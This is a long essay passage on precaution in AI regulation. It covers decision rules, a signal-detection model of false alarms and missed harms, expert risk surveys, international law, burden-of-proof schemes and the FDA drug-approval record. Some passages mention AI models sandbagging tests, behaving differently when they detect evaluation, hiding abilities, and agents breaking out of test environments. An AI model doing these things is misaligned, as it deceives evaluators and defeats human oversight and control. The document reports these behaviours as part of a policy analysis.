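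Greg Bognar, another philosopher, thinks the precautionary principle is unnecessary because a regulator who treated every outcome as equally likely and maximised expected value would make the same choices in the cases Gardiner picks out. Critics reply that the equal probabilities are made up and give an illusion of control.

Minimax regret is a rival rule that gives some weight to lost benefits. The regret of an outcome is the gap between it and the best result any option would have achieved in the same circumstances. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Sven Ove Hansson illustrates this with a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's harm to animals as −5.

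| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | 7 |

Minimax regret leads to treating the lake, while maximin leads to leaving it alone, since a worst outcome of −12 is better than −17. Hansson considers leaving the lake alone the truly precautionary choice, because it avoids the worst result. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret, partly because it can justify a precaution that might not work.

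A national ban on a dangerous model resembles the lake case. It might prevent the harm, be unnecessary, or fail because the model arrives from abroad, leaving the country with the harm and without the benefits. Maximin counts against the ban because of that last possibility, while minimax regret favours it if the harm is large enough. So maximin is not always the more restrictive rule. Both rules ignore probabilities, even though a 1% chance that a model is harmful calls for a different response from a 50% chance.

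### The value of waiting, and of not waiting

If the facts may become clearer later, a regulator also has to choose when to make the decision. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible choice has an easily overlooked disadvantage, because it removes the chance to use what people learn afterwards. Economists call the value of keeping that chance quasi-option value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing a valley is worth 20, and that preserving it will turn out to be worth either 30 or nothing, with equal chances. Preservation is worth 15 on average, so development is the better choice if the owner must decide now. But suppose a year's study would show what preservation is worth, and the delay would reduce the payoff by 1. Half the time the owner would keep the valley, worth 30, and half the time develop it, worth 20. That averages 25, or 24 after the delay.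 Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than developing now, even to an owner who does not mind risk.

Christian Gollier and co-authors extended the idea in 2000 to pollutants that build up over time, as Kaivanto (2025) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*. In their model, greater scientific uncertainty can justify stricter limits today, depending on people's attitudes to risk. One sufficient condition is that people's "prudence" (how much an uncertain future makes them save) is at least twice their risk aversion, as economists define both terms. In a common textbook model, where people react the same way to a given percentage loss regardless of wealth, this means a coefficient of relative risk aversion of one or less, and many economists put it higher. The model therefore supports precaution in some cases but doesn't show that more uncertainty always justifies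 more precaution.

Irreversibility can also be a reason not to wait. Chisholm and Clarke point out that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so the effects of delaying controls are hard to undo. With AI, publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but delaying a model can cause irreversible harm too, if a patient dies whom the model would have saved.

The argument also assumes that people will learn something while they wait. Adam Thierer, the best-known advocate of "permissionless innovation", thinks they often won't. This policy lets people try new technologies and business models by default and uses the law to deal with problems as they appear. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) argues that only experience reveals certain failures and how to correct them. A rule written in advance can therefore restrict harmless things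 and still miss unforeseen harm.

Delaying a release is most valuable when research can continue without it and the release cannot be undone. The case for releasing is strongest when researchers can learn more only from real use and the developer can withdraw the product. A small release through hosted access lets the developer learn something from real use and still cut off access, an ability it permanently loses if it publishes the weights.

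Thierer makes an exception for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", and gives autonomous weapons as an example. Because the list uses "or", a catastrophic harm might qualify even if it were unlikely. This reading would bring Thierer's position close to the weak form of the precautionary principle, except that critics of a technology would have to prove their case with a proper analysis of risks and benefits.

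Permissionless innovation is related to the "innovation principle", which a group of European industrial companies has promoted since 2013. The group asks EU institutions to assess and address the effect of any proposed rule on innovation. On a modest reading, regulators need only consider what is lost when they restrict a technology that turns out to be safe. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, goes further and argues that "speculative concerns" should not hold back concrete benefits. Kaivanto calls this position a mirror image of the super-strong precautionary principle.

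### A model with both kinds of error

Kim Kaivanto of Lancaster University argues that the weak precautionary principle and the weak innovation principle are compatible, because the same calculation can support either. The calculation comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling a faint signal from noise.

Suppose a regulator must either block or release a new model. Testing gives the model a score, and higher scores are more worrying. Kaivanto represents the scores of safe and harmful models as two bell curves of equal width, with the harmful curve further to the right. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the test's discriminability, or d′ ("d-prime"). At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the test is no better than tossing a coin. At d′ = 3 they overlap only a little.

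The regulator blocks every model that scores above some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more harmful models but also blocks more safe ones. Besides d′, the best cut-off depends on:

- *p*, the prior probability that the model is harmful, before anyone sees its score;
- *F*, the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to block a safe model than to release it;
- *M*, the cost of a missed harm, meaning how much worse it is to release a harmful model than to block it.

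At any given score, the regulator should block if the expected cost of releasing is higher than the expected cost of blocking. This is true whenever a harmful model is more than *L* times as likely as a safe one to produce that score, where

*L* = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*F* / *M*).

For bell curves of equal width, the cut-off is then

*x* = d′/2 + ln(*L*)/d′,

measured in standard deviations from the peak of the safe curve.

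When *L* is very small, because harm is likely or would be far worse than a false alarm, the cut-off is so low that practically every model fails, whatever its score. Kaivanto calls this the red zone, where the weak precautionary principle applies and the regulator should intervene without waiting for better science. Practically every model passes when *L* is very large, which is the green zone, where the weak innovation principle applies. Between them is an amber zone, which Kaivanto describes as "wait-and-monitor". The boundaries between zones depend on how small a chance of surprise the regulator will tolerate. In Kaivanto's illustrations, the red zone begins when the best rule would block about 99.6% of safe models.

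The calculation also answers Sunstein's objection, because any new risk that a precaution creates counts against taking it. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, some of the substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals and others contributed to global warming. Kaivanto would count such harms against the phase-out, which makes a decision to restrict less likely. Quasi-option value counts in favor of restriction, as part of the loss from wrongly releasing something harmful.

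Precaution can be justified only for a particular measure, not in general, because the costs depend on the measure. A three-month delay, for example, has a different false-alarm cost from a total ban. Kaivanto would first identify the measures that fall in the red zone, then use cost-benefit analysis to choose among them.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a new model has a 0.02 chance of being harmful, wrongly blocking it causes a loss of 1, and wrongly releasing it causes a loss of 200. Then *L* = (0.98/0.02) × (1/200) = 49/200 = 0.245, and its natural logarithm is about −1.41.

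With a poor test (d′ = 1), the cut-off is 0.5 − 1.41 = −0.91. About 82% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.91 standard deviations below its peak, so the regulator blocks about 82% of safe models. The harmful curve peaks at 1, which is 1.91 standard deviations above the cut-off, so about 3% of harmful models get through. With a good test (d′ = 3), the cut-off is 1.5 − 0.47 = 1.03, and the regulator blocks only about 15% of safe models and misses about 2% of harmful ones.

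The better test hardly changes how many harmful models get through. Nearly all of the benefit goes to the developers and users of safe models, so companies that complain about false alarms have a strong interest in better tests.

The average loss per decision is 4 if the regulator releases everything and 0.98 if it blocks everything. Using the poor test reduces the average loss only to 0.91, while using the good test reduces it to 0.25. With a poor test and these losses, blocking everything is therefore almost as good as the best possible rule.

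The results are sensitive to the prior:

| Chance of harm | *L* | Safe models blocked, d′ = 1 | Harmful models missed, d′ = 1 | Safe models blocked, d′ = 3 | Harmful models missed, d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.0 | 2% | 87% | 2% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 0.995 | 31% | 31% | 7% | 7% |
| 2% | 0.245 | 82% | 3% | 15% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.045 | 99.5% | 0.02% | 32% | 0.6% |

With the poor test, a regulator who thinks the chance of harm is 0.1% should let nearly everything through, and one who thinks it is 10% should block nearly everything. Few people could confidently say which figure is right for the next large language model.

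Better tests also make disagreements about values matter less. A second regulator might give a missed harm a weight of 20 instead of 200, with the chance of harm still 2%. If the test is worthless, the first regulator blocks everything and the second releases everything. At d′ = 1, the first blocks 82% of safe models and the second blocks 8%. At d′ = 3, these figures fall to 15% and 4%. Kaivanto makes the same point about public trust, arguing that when people stop believing the tests, d′ is zero for them and they split into opposing camps.

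The usual scientific standard is also a poor guide for a regulator. Many fields accept a finding only if chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch* (Kaivanto and Kwon, 2015) describes the principle as a rough correction for this fixed threshold, which ignores how serious each kind of error is. In the example with d′ = 1, a regulator who limited false alarms to 5% would miss 74% of harmful models, for an average loss of about 3.0, three times the loss from blocking every model.

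This analysis assumes that the regulator knows how good the test is. Häggström doubts that anyone knows this for the most advanced models. No finite set of tests can cover every situation in which a model will be used, people keep finding new abilities for months after a release, and a capable model might behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose the regulator overestimates the test, believing that d′ is 3 when it is really 1. The cut-off of 1.03 would then let through about 51% of harmful models, and the average loss would be 2.2, more than twice the loss from blocking everything without a test.

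Kaivanto's traffic lights can also be misleading. The rule that blocks 82% of safe models is in the amber zone because some decisions still depend on the score. For the example to move into the red zone at d′ = 1, the loss from a missed harm would have to rise from 200 to about 1,150. At d′ = 3, it would have to exceed 12 million, because ignoring a good test is hard to justify. In the amber zone, the mathematics implies only that the regulator should follow the test result. Kaivanto adds the advice to "wait and monitor", which makes sense only if waiting will bring better evidence.

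### Do general-purpose models suit sandboxes?

Kaivanto's practical advice concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tries out a new product for a limited time, often six months, while a regulator watches and sometimes relaxes a rule. Britain's financial regulator popularised the term in 2016, and a World Bank survey in 2020 found 73 sandboxes for financial technology in 57 countries. In May 2024 Britain's medicines regulator opened one, the AI Airlock, for AI medical devices. A sandbox limits the damage a mistake can do and helps the regulator learn about both the test and the costs, so it should keep a product in the amber zone until the regulator can make a better decision.

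But Kaivanto thinks sandboxes are poorly suited to general-purpose models. These models have so many possible uses, by careless and malicious people as well as sensible ones, that nobody can work out the losses from each of the two errors. A sandbox can test a symptom checker built on a language model but not the model itself. Kaivanto found no sandbox that expressly covered such models in an OECD survey or a global database of sandboxes.

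That absence is weak evidence, because sandboxes offer relief from rules, and a developer who is already free to release a model has little reason to enter one.

The argument about costs also applies to red and green lights. If nobody can estimate *F* and *M* for a general-purpose model, regulators cannot use the calculation to choose either one, and they still have to decide. Kaivanto accepts that sandboxes might work for these models on some other theoretical basis. One possible basis is that a regulator may be able to estimate the cost of a particular danger, such as help with a cyberattack, without listing every use of the model. A limited trial can also reveal uses and harms that nobody had listed, which is part of the reason for holding one.

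A small trial has a different weakness, which Kaivanto's account omits. Suppose 1% of users get the model. If harm and benefit both shrink in proportion, the damage from a missed harm falls from 200 to 2 and the damage from a false alarm falls from 1 to 0.01, so *L* is still 0.245. Limiting the scale helps only if the harm shrinks faster than the benefit, or if we learn something valuable from the trial. Harm from fraud and bad medical advice might well shrink in proportion to the benefit, and the case for a trial then depends on what we will learn from it. The limit on scale may not hold for an agent that can break out of its test environment.

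Kaivanto's conclusion therefore seems right for models whose weights anyone can download and for agents that might escape. It is too pessimistic about models that a developer rents out and can switch off, as long as someone measures what happens during the trial.

### Infinite losses and tiny probabilities

The calculation works only if the harm is finite. Some people regard human extinction, or the loss of an ecosystem, as a harm that no benefit could justify. Psychologists call this a protected value. A protected value makes *M* infinite, so *L* is zero and the regulator blocks every model, however good the test and however small the chance of harm.

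Treating extinction as infinitely bad violates the continuity axiom, a standard assumption of decision theory. Suppose someone prefers a cure for cancer to life as it is now, and life as it is now to extinction. According to the axiom, this person would find some gamble between the cure and extinction exactly as good as life now. If extinction is infinitely bad, no such gamble exists, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction is too much.

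Infinite losses also make it impossible to compare dangers. A 1% chance and a 50% chance of an infinite loss both have an infinite expected loss, so cutting the risk from 50% to 1% appears to achieve nothing. And if an advocate of AI replies that blocking it would also cause an infinite loss, because only AI can save humanity from some other catastrophe, *L* becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

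A regulator could avoid infinite values by always choosing the option with the lowest chance of extinction and considering everything else only to break ties. Under this rule, a 1% chance of extinction is better than a 50% chance, but even the slightest reduction in that chance outweighs any other good. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914.

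A common remedy is to ignore any probability below a fixed threshold. Kaivanto objects that the right threshold depends on how bad each type of error would be and on the quality of the test, so no single threshold suits every case.

Finite but enormous losses cause a similar dispute. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Counting 10 quadrillion possible future people raises this to 10 billion. Häggström takes the first figure seriously but won't rest the case on it, because the argument resembles Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* distrusts such calculations because people reason badly about minuscule probabilities and would also have to consider countless other bizarre possibilities that are just as unlikely,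 some of which would support the opposite choice.

Giving extra weight to bad outcomes does not settle whether early restriction is rational either. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that a decision theory that does this will sometimes recommend hastening extinction, because a long future full of suffering might be worse.

The comparison with Pascal applies only if the probability is tiny. Aaronson's limit of 2% is not tiny, and Häggström warns against applying it to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

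Under Kaivanto's formula, the decision depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. If the tests are worthless, the regulator should block a model whenever *L* is less than 1. For a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, that means blocking it only if a false alarm would cause fewer than about 8,000 deaths, and a long delay to a medically useful model might well cause more. At a 1% chance, the threshold is about 80 million deaths, more than occur worldwide each year from all causes.

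Those figures apply only if blocking the model removes the danger. If a year's delay only reduced the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, it would save about 8 million lives in expectation. If nobody used the year to make the model safer, it might save none.

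## How much evidence should regulators need, and who should supply it?

The signal-detection calculation is only as good as the regulator's estimates of how likely harm is and how good the tests are. The companies that train the newest language models hold much of the information that could improve those estimates. Governments therefore have to decide how much evidence they need before they act, and whom they can require to produce it.

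### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt ineffective or harmful rules that are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report, which draws on more than 100 experts, recommends neither course.

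Tests before release are unreliable evidence. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models retrained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, and in experiments some have scored below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

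Other evidence exists, but the public can't see it. A developer knows what data it used, what safety problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests, but it may publish little of this. The best models also improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who lead the safety report, explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to publish an early update to its first edition.

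David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows yet which changes it needs. By the time its effects are plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem.

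In Collingridge's version, waiting makes a technology harder to correct because people come to depend on it. This is already happening with language models, a few of which underlie products in healthcare, finance and education. A single fault in one of these models can therefore spread across all three sectors, and repairing it disrupts everyone who relies on the model. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that remain easy to correct. For language models, this would be a reason to choose hosted access over published weights, and to avoid having every hospital depend on the same model, even before anyone has identified a particular harm.

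The evidence dilemma is partly easier to resolve for large language models because companies already have some of the evidence that regulators lack. Regulators can order a company to hand over its test results, which they can't do with evidence that scientists have yet to discover.

### Wait for evidence, or order it?

Opponents of new AI laws often ask for policy based on evidence, as in the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's piece "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a very high standard of evidence favours delay and leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to measure or have not yet happened. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil-fuel industry in the 1980s also called for more research before regulation. They still want governments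 to care about evidence, and they want the first AI rules to help people find and study the risks.

The comparison with tobacco only partly fits. By the mid-1960s, researchers had strong statistical evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but tobacco companies still disputed it. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause human extinction. The comparison works better for dangers that a developer has seen in its own tests but outsiders have not.

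The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and nineteen co-authors argue similarly in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Science, 2025) that policy should produce evidence as well as rely on it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which cites both papers, proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, work out where researchers agree.

As Sunstein's graded responses imply, a rule that makes a company report its findings needs less evidence than a rule that delays a product, because the company loses only some staff time and perhaps some secrecy if the alarm is false. Starting with reporting rules seems the best available answer to the evidence dilemma, but it is incomplete, because a government that has gathered the evidence still has to decide what to do about it, perhaps quickly.

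In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, a chartered engineer's blog post from October, prof serious (2026) worries mainly about speed. The engineer fears that uncertainty will justify restrictions that prevent the experiments that would reduce it. Rules can also shape the design of a young technology, and that design may outlast them. The engineer instead proposes an observatory with access to data on how people use AI and to reports of incidents and near misses, and with a direct route to bodies that can change a system or restrict a use.

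This approach is more precautionary than it sounds, because the engineer would let regulators act on tests and near misses "before people suffer harm". The agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 would presumably count as near misses. An observatory would also need a law compelling companies to report, which legislators would have to pass before the harms were clear. The approach suits harms that start small and recur, such as bad medical advice, but offers much less protection against a harm that is irreversible the first time it happens.

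Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely less on predicting what a model will do. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society, rather than to a separate species. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience, a society's ability to resist shocks, absorb them and recover, the most neglected defence against AI risks and argues for making it central. To prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, hospitals might patch their software faster, keep separate backups and practise working without computers.

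These precautions help whichever model the attacker uses, including one that anyone can download. This matters to Kapoor and colleagues because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They accept that slowing AI down "can buy valuable time", but criticise both people who treat slower progress as the main way to stay safe and people who want to preserve existing institutions as they are. As an early warning, they plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first test, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

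In the essay, Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to change society slowly because the pace depends on how fast people and organisations can change. That slowness is also a problem for resilience. A hospital that takes years to adopt a useful model may also take years to replace insecure software, while an attacker can act without institutional approval. Resilience also tends to shift the cost of safety from the developer to the public, unless a law makes developers contribute. It cannot help with extinction, because nobody would be left to recover.

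### What 272 experts expect

How much this matters depends on how likely serious harm is. When there are no past cases to count, researchers sometimes ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

Over three rounds of questions in late 2025, a group of 272 experts judged how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause each of five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, covered harms such as more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The experts considered one future in which governments and companies carried on as they were, and another in which they took "pragmatic" precautions.

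With no new precautions, the five risks with the highest expected severity were:

- AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design
- competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems
- the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks
- the concentration of power
- false information

The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and competition a 16.6% chance. They put 18 of the 24 risks above 10%. With precautions, they still put all 24 above 5% and five above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and concentrated power.

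These numbers are hard to take literally. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be about 85%. The risks overlap, since an AI system that helped to make a bioweapon could count under two headings, so the implied chance is lower, but still startling. The threshold is also uneven, because it treats a loss of $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths. That values a life at $100,000, whereas American agencies use more than $10 million when they weigh the benefits of safety rules. A bad hurricane can cause a loss of $100 billion, so an expert who was thinking of money may have given a high probability to something far less terrible than a million deaths.

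Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and describe the results as averages of belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A few very high answers can raise an average. Reading other people's reasons can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also spread mistakes.

The ranking is probably more useful than the percentages, because the experts applied one scale to every risk. But the order of dangerous capabilities and competition means little, because both had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 and the margins of error around their chances of catastrophe overlap.

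The experts gave most responsibility for dealing with the risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought users and the general public were the most exposed. Responsibility here combined the ability to reduce a risk, an obligation to do so, and causal influence over whether the harm happens. Experts know something about who is able to act, so the study is decent evidence that developers can do more than users to find and reduce the risks. They have no special authority on who ought to bear an obligation. The study also shows that many informed people take the threats seriously, which may be enough to justify asking for more information. It cannot show that a particular restriction would work or do more good than harm.

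### Does international law already require action?

For Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, serious concern among experts is enough to create a legal duty. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Many experts think AI might cause human extinction and others disagree, so the threat is grave, irreversible and scientifically uncertain.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it covers such threats outside environmental policy too.
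3. The principle obliges states to act and does not merely permit it.
4. The human right to life supports the same duty, and people can bring human-rights complaints before existing courts and committees.
5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI, including development by private companies.

The second step is doubtful, and the article's footnotes contain much of the evidence against it. In 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law, meaning law that binds states without a treaty. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend" in that direction. The full tribunal said in 2024 that states must apply a precautionary approach to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea, but that case concerned the environment.

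The precautionary principle has less legal support outside environmental law. Treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety contain versions of it, and a European Union court has extended it to health and consumer safety, though only within EU law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argues that in general international law it applies only to the environment. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI does not specifically address extinction, but it requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

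On the third step, the Rio Declaration forbids states from using scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, which is weaker than ordering them to act. Druzin and colleagues have better support in the tribunal's 2011 opinion, under which a state's duty of care covers "plausible indications of potential risks". But they also argue that no AI product should reach the market until developers fully understand its potential adverse effects. This is close to the super-strong form of the principle and would keep practically every language model off the market. They concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice declined to read a precautionary approach as reversing that burden.

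The right to life offers the argument some support. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to guard against dangers from a rubbish tip and a reservoir, but engineers already understood those dangers. The United Nations Human Rights Committee asks states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life and endorses precaution for environmental damage and climate change. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the committee considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. It found that Australia had violated other rights of the islanders who complained, but not their right to life.

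Critics also object that the benefits of AI are certain while extinction is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that Cass Sunstein, whom these critics often cite, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. This is an answer to people who reject all precaution, but not to those who doubt that the threat is realistic.

The argument for precaution probably supports a duty to investigate more strongly than a duty to restrict. In 2001 the law-of-the-sea tribunal told Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear-fuel plant, because "prudence and caution" required it. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a state may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists when it sets health policy. None of this settles whether a state should write one general statute or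 many narrow rules, and Druzin and colleagues leave that question open.

### Four ways to place the burden of proof

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguished between measures triggered by new evidence of risk and measures that require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. The choice between them matters most when test results are inconclusive.

| | Who must show what | If the tests are inconclusive |
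|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer reports what it knows about its model's training, tests and incidents | Release goes ahead, but outsiders can see the doubt |
| Outside testing | Independent testers look for dangers | Release goes ahead, unless a rule says otherwise |
| Safety case | The developer argues, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a particular setting | Release waits, if a regulator must first accept the case |
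| If-then commitment | Tests show whether the model has a capability named in advance; if so, the developer adds the promised safeguards | It depends on how the commitment defines the trigger |

Requiring disclosure burdens developers least. One reason to require it is that whoever is causing a threat may hold most of the information about it, as International Court of Justice judge Christopher Weeramantry pointed out in a 1995 dissent on French nuclear tests. For language models, even a description of the training data can be valuable, because researchers have shown that filtering the data can keep a model from learning about biological threats. Companies have legitimate reasons, such as security, to keep some of this secret, but secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed material. Giving sensitive details to a regulator in confidence would resolve part of that conflict, provided the regulator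 has staff who can understand them.

Outside testing reduces the risk that a developer will judge its own work too favorably. It includes audits, which are formal reviews of a model or a company, and red-teaming, in which people act as attackers. Results depend on who the testers are, how many rounds of attack they try and how much access they get. Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low.

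If testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could still be one in a thousand. At that rate, a model that holds a million conversations a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million, testers would need about three million clean trials. Even that assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. After 3,000 clean trials, a rule that requires testers to prove danger would therefore allow release, while a rule that requires the developer to prove a failure rate below one in a million would delay it.

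**Safety cases** put the burden of proof on the developer most clearly. The simplest argument is that the model cannot do the harm in question. If it can, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold, which is harder to prove. Companies in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability standards, but computer scientists cannot yet give such assurances for language models. A safety case also covers a particular setting, so one for a symptom checker would provide little evidence about a general chatbot built on the same model. A regulator could accept a case for limited hosted access and reject one for publishing the weights, because publication is irreversible.

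**If-then commitments** let a developer continue without proving that its model is safe until the model reaches a stated level of capability. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing risks from more capable models, and several include if-then commitments. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, where they set the thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. According to Bengio and colleagues, as of February 2026 there was no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable.

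The wording of a safeguard rule determines what happens when test results are unclear. If a rule requires extra safeguards only when tests show that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, an unclear result triggers none, whereas a rule that requires them unless tests rule this out would still apply. Several companies took the second approach in 2025, releasing new models with additional safeguards when they could not rule out such help. Even the stricter rule could fail if a model hides its abilities during testing, because the results could wrongly appear to rule out the risk.

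## What did caution gain and cost in medicines, aviation, nuclear power and other fields?

For more than half a century, makers of medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors have had to convince a regulator that their products are safe before anyone could use them. Their history gives some evidence of what happens when the maker bears the burden of proof, although no country ran a proper experiment. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), a working paper from George Washington University, examines commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet to assess whether AI needs an entirely new framework or whether existing principles and agencies can deal with at least some of its risks. The answer depends largely on why the older rules worked.

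### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe defects, often missing or shortened limbs, in around 10,000 babies. The United States avoided almost all of this harm. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from September 1960, thought the evidence of safety was thin and kept asking for more until the German maker withdrew the drug in November 1961.

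As the economist Sam Peltzman explains in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the law already allowed the FDA to refuse a drug whose maker had not shown it to be safe. The agency had at most 180 days to do so, but Kelsey got round the limit by ruling the application incomplete, which restarted the clock with each new submission. Congress then amended the law in 1962 to remove the time limit, give the FDA control over human trials, and require proof that a drug is effective as well as safe.

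The Cato Institute (2024) disputes the usual lesson drawn from thalidomide. The FDA was still reviewing the drug and had not rejected it, and Cato quotes two drug researchers who think that even the 1962 rules would not have kept it off the American market. Most rats and mice tolerate thalidomide, so animal tests could easily have missed the danger.

Thalidomide is a good argument for better testing but a weaker one for delay. The fourteen-month delay gave evidence of harm time to arrive from Europe, and the 1962 law gave reviewers explicit power to do what Kelsey had had to improvise. But the delay worked only because other countries had already allowed the drug. If every regulator had held it back while asking for the same inadequate tests, nobody would have learned what was wrong with it.

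American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Because the number of new drugs also changes for other reasons, Peltzman estimated the new law's effect by modelling how many drugs companies would have introduced without it. The model predicts new drugs from the size of the prescription market about two years earlier, spending on doctors, and the number of drugs already available. It explains 80% of the variation from 1948 to 1962 and predicts about 41 new drugs a year afterwards, some 25 more than companies introduced.

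A comparison with Britain supports the same conclusion. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71. Peltzman then compared the value of the useful drugs patients lost with the money they no longer wasted on useless ones. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

The fall in new drugs is real, but the size of the loss is much less certain. Peltzman's model estimates four quantities from 15 yearly figures. New drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. In the model, the market causes this slump and a recovery follows, but that recovery never came. The same figures could also mean that the easy discoveries had run out. Research productivity also fell in Britain, though by less.

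The estimate of the net loss has two further weaknesses. Peltzman treats drug safety separately, so the 5 to 10% excludes any injuries that the law prevented. The calculation also assumes that doctors learn from experience which drugs are worth prescribing, which is hard when many patients would have recovered anyway. The FDA later reviewed drugs that it had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years.

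Critics of the FDA have tried several times to establish whether it is too strict or too lax, but an older Cato Institute essay concedes that there is "no obvious way to decide who is right". Changes in review speed offer better evidence, because they alter one part of the system and leave the rest in place. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for deadlines on its decisions. The economist Tomas Philipson and co-authors estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that patients had lost at most 56,000 years of life to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

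The deadlines also did some harm. Approvals clustered just before each deadline, and the drugs that the FDA approved then had more safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. So the extra reviewers may have done more good than the deadlines.

Covid-19 vaccines are the most dramatic case of faster approval. In 2020 companies overlapped testing stages they would normally have run one after another, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Pfizer's main trial still had about 43,000 volunteers. In the signal-detection model, governments paid to get a good test sooner rather than simply moving the cut-off.

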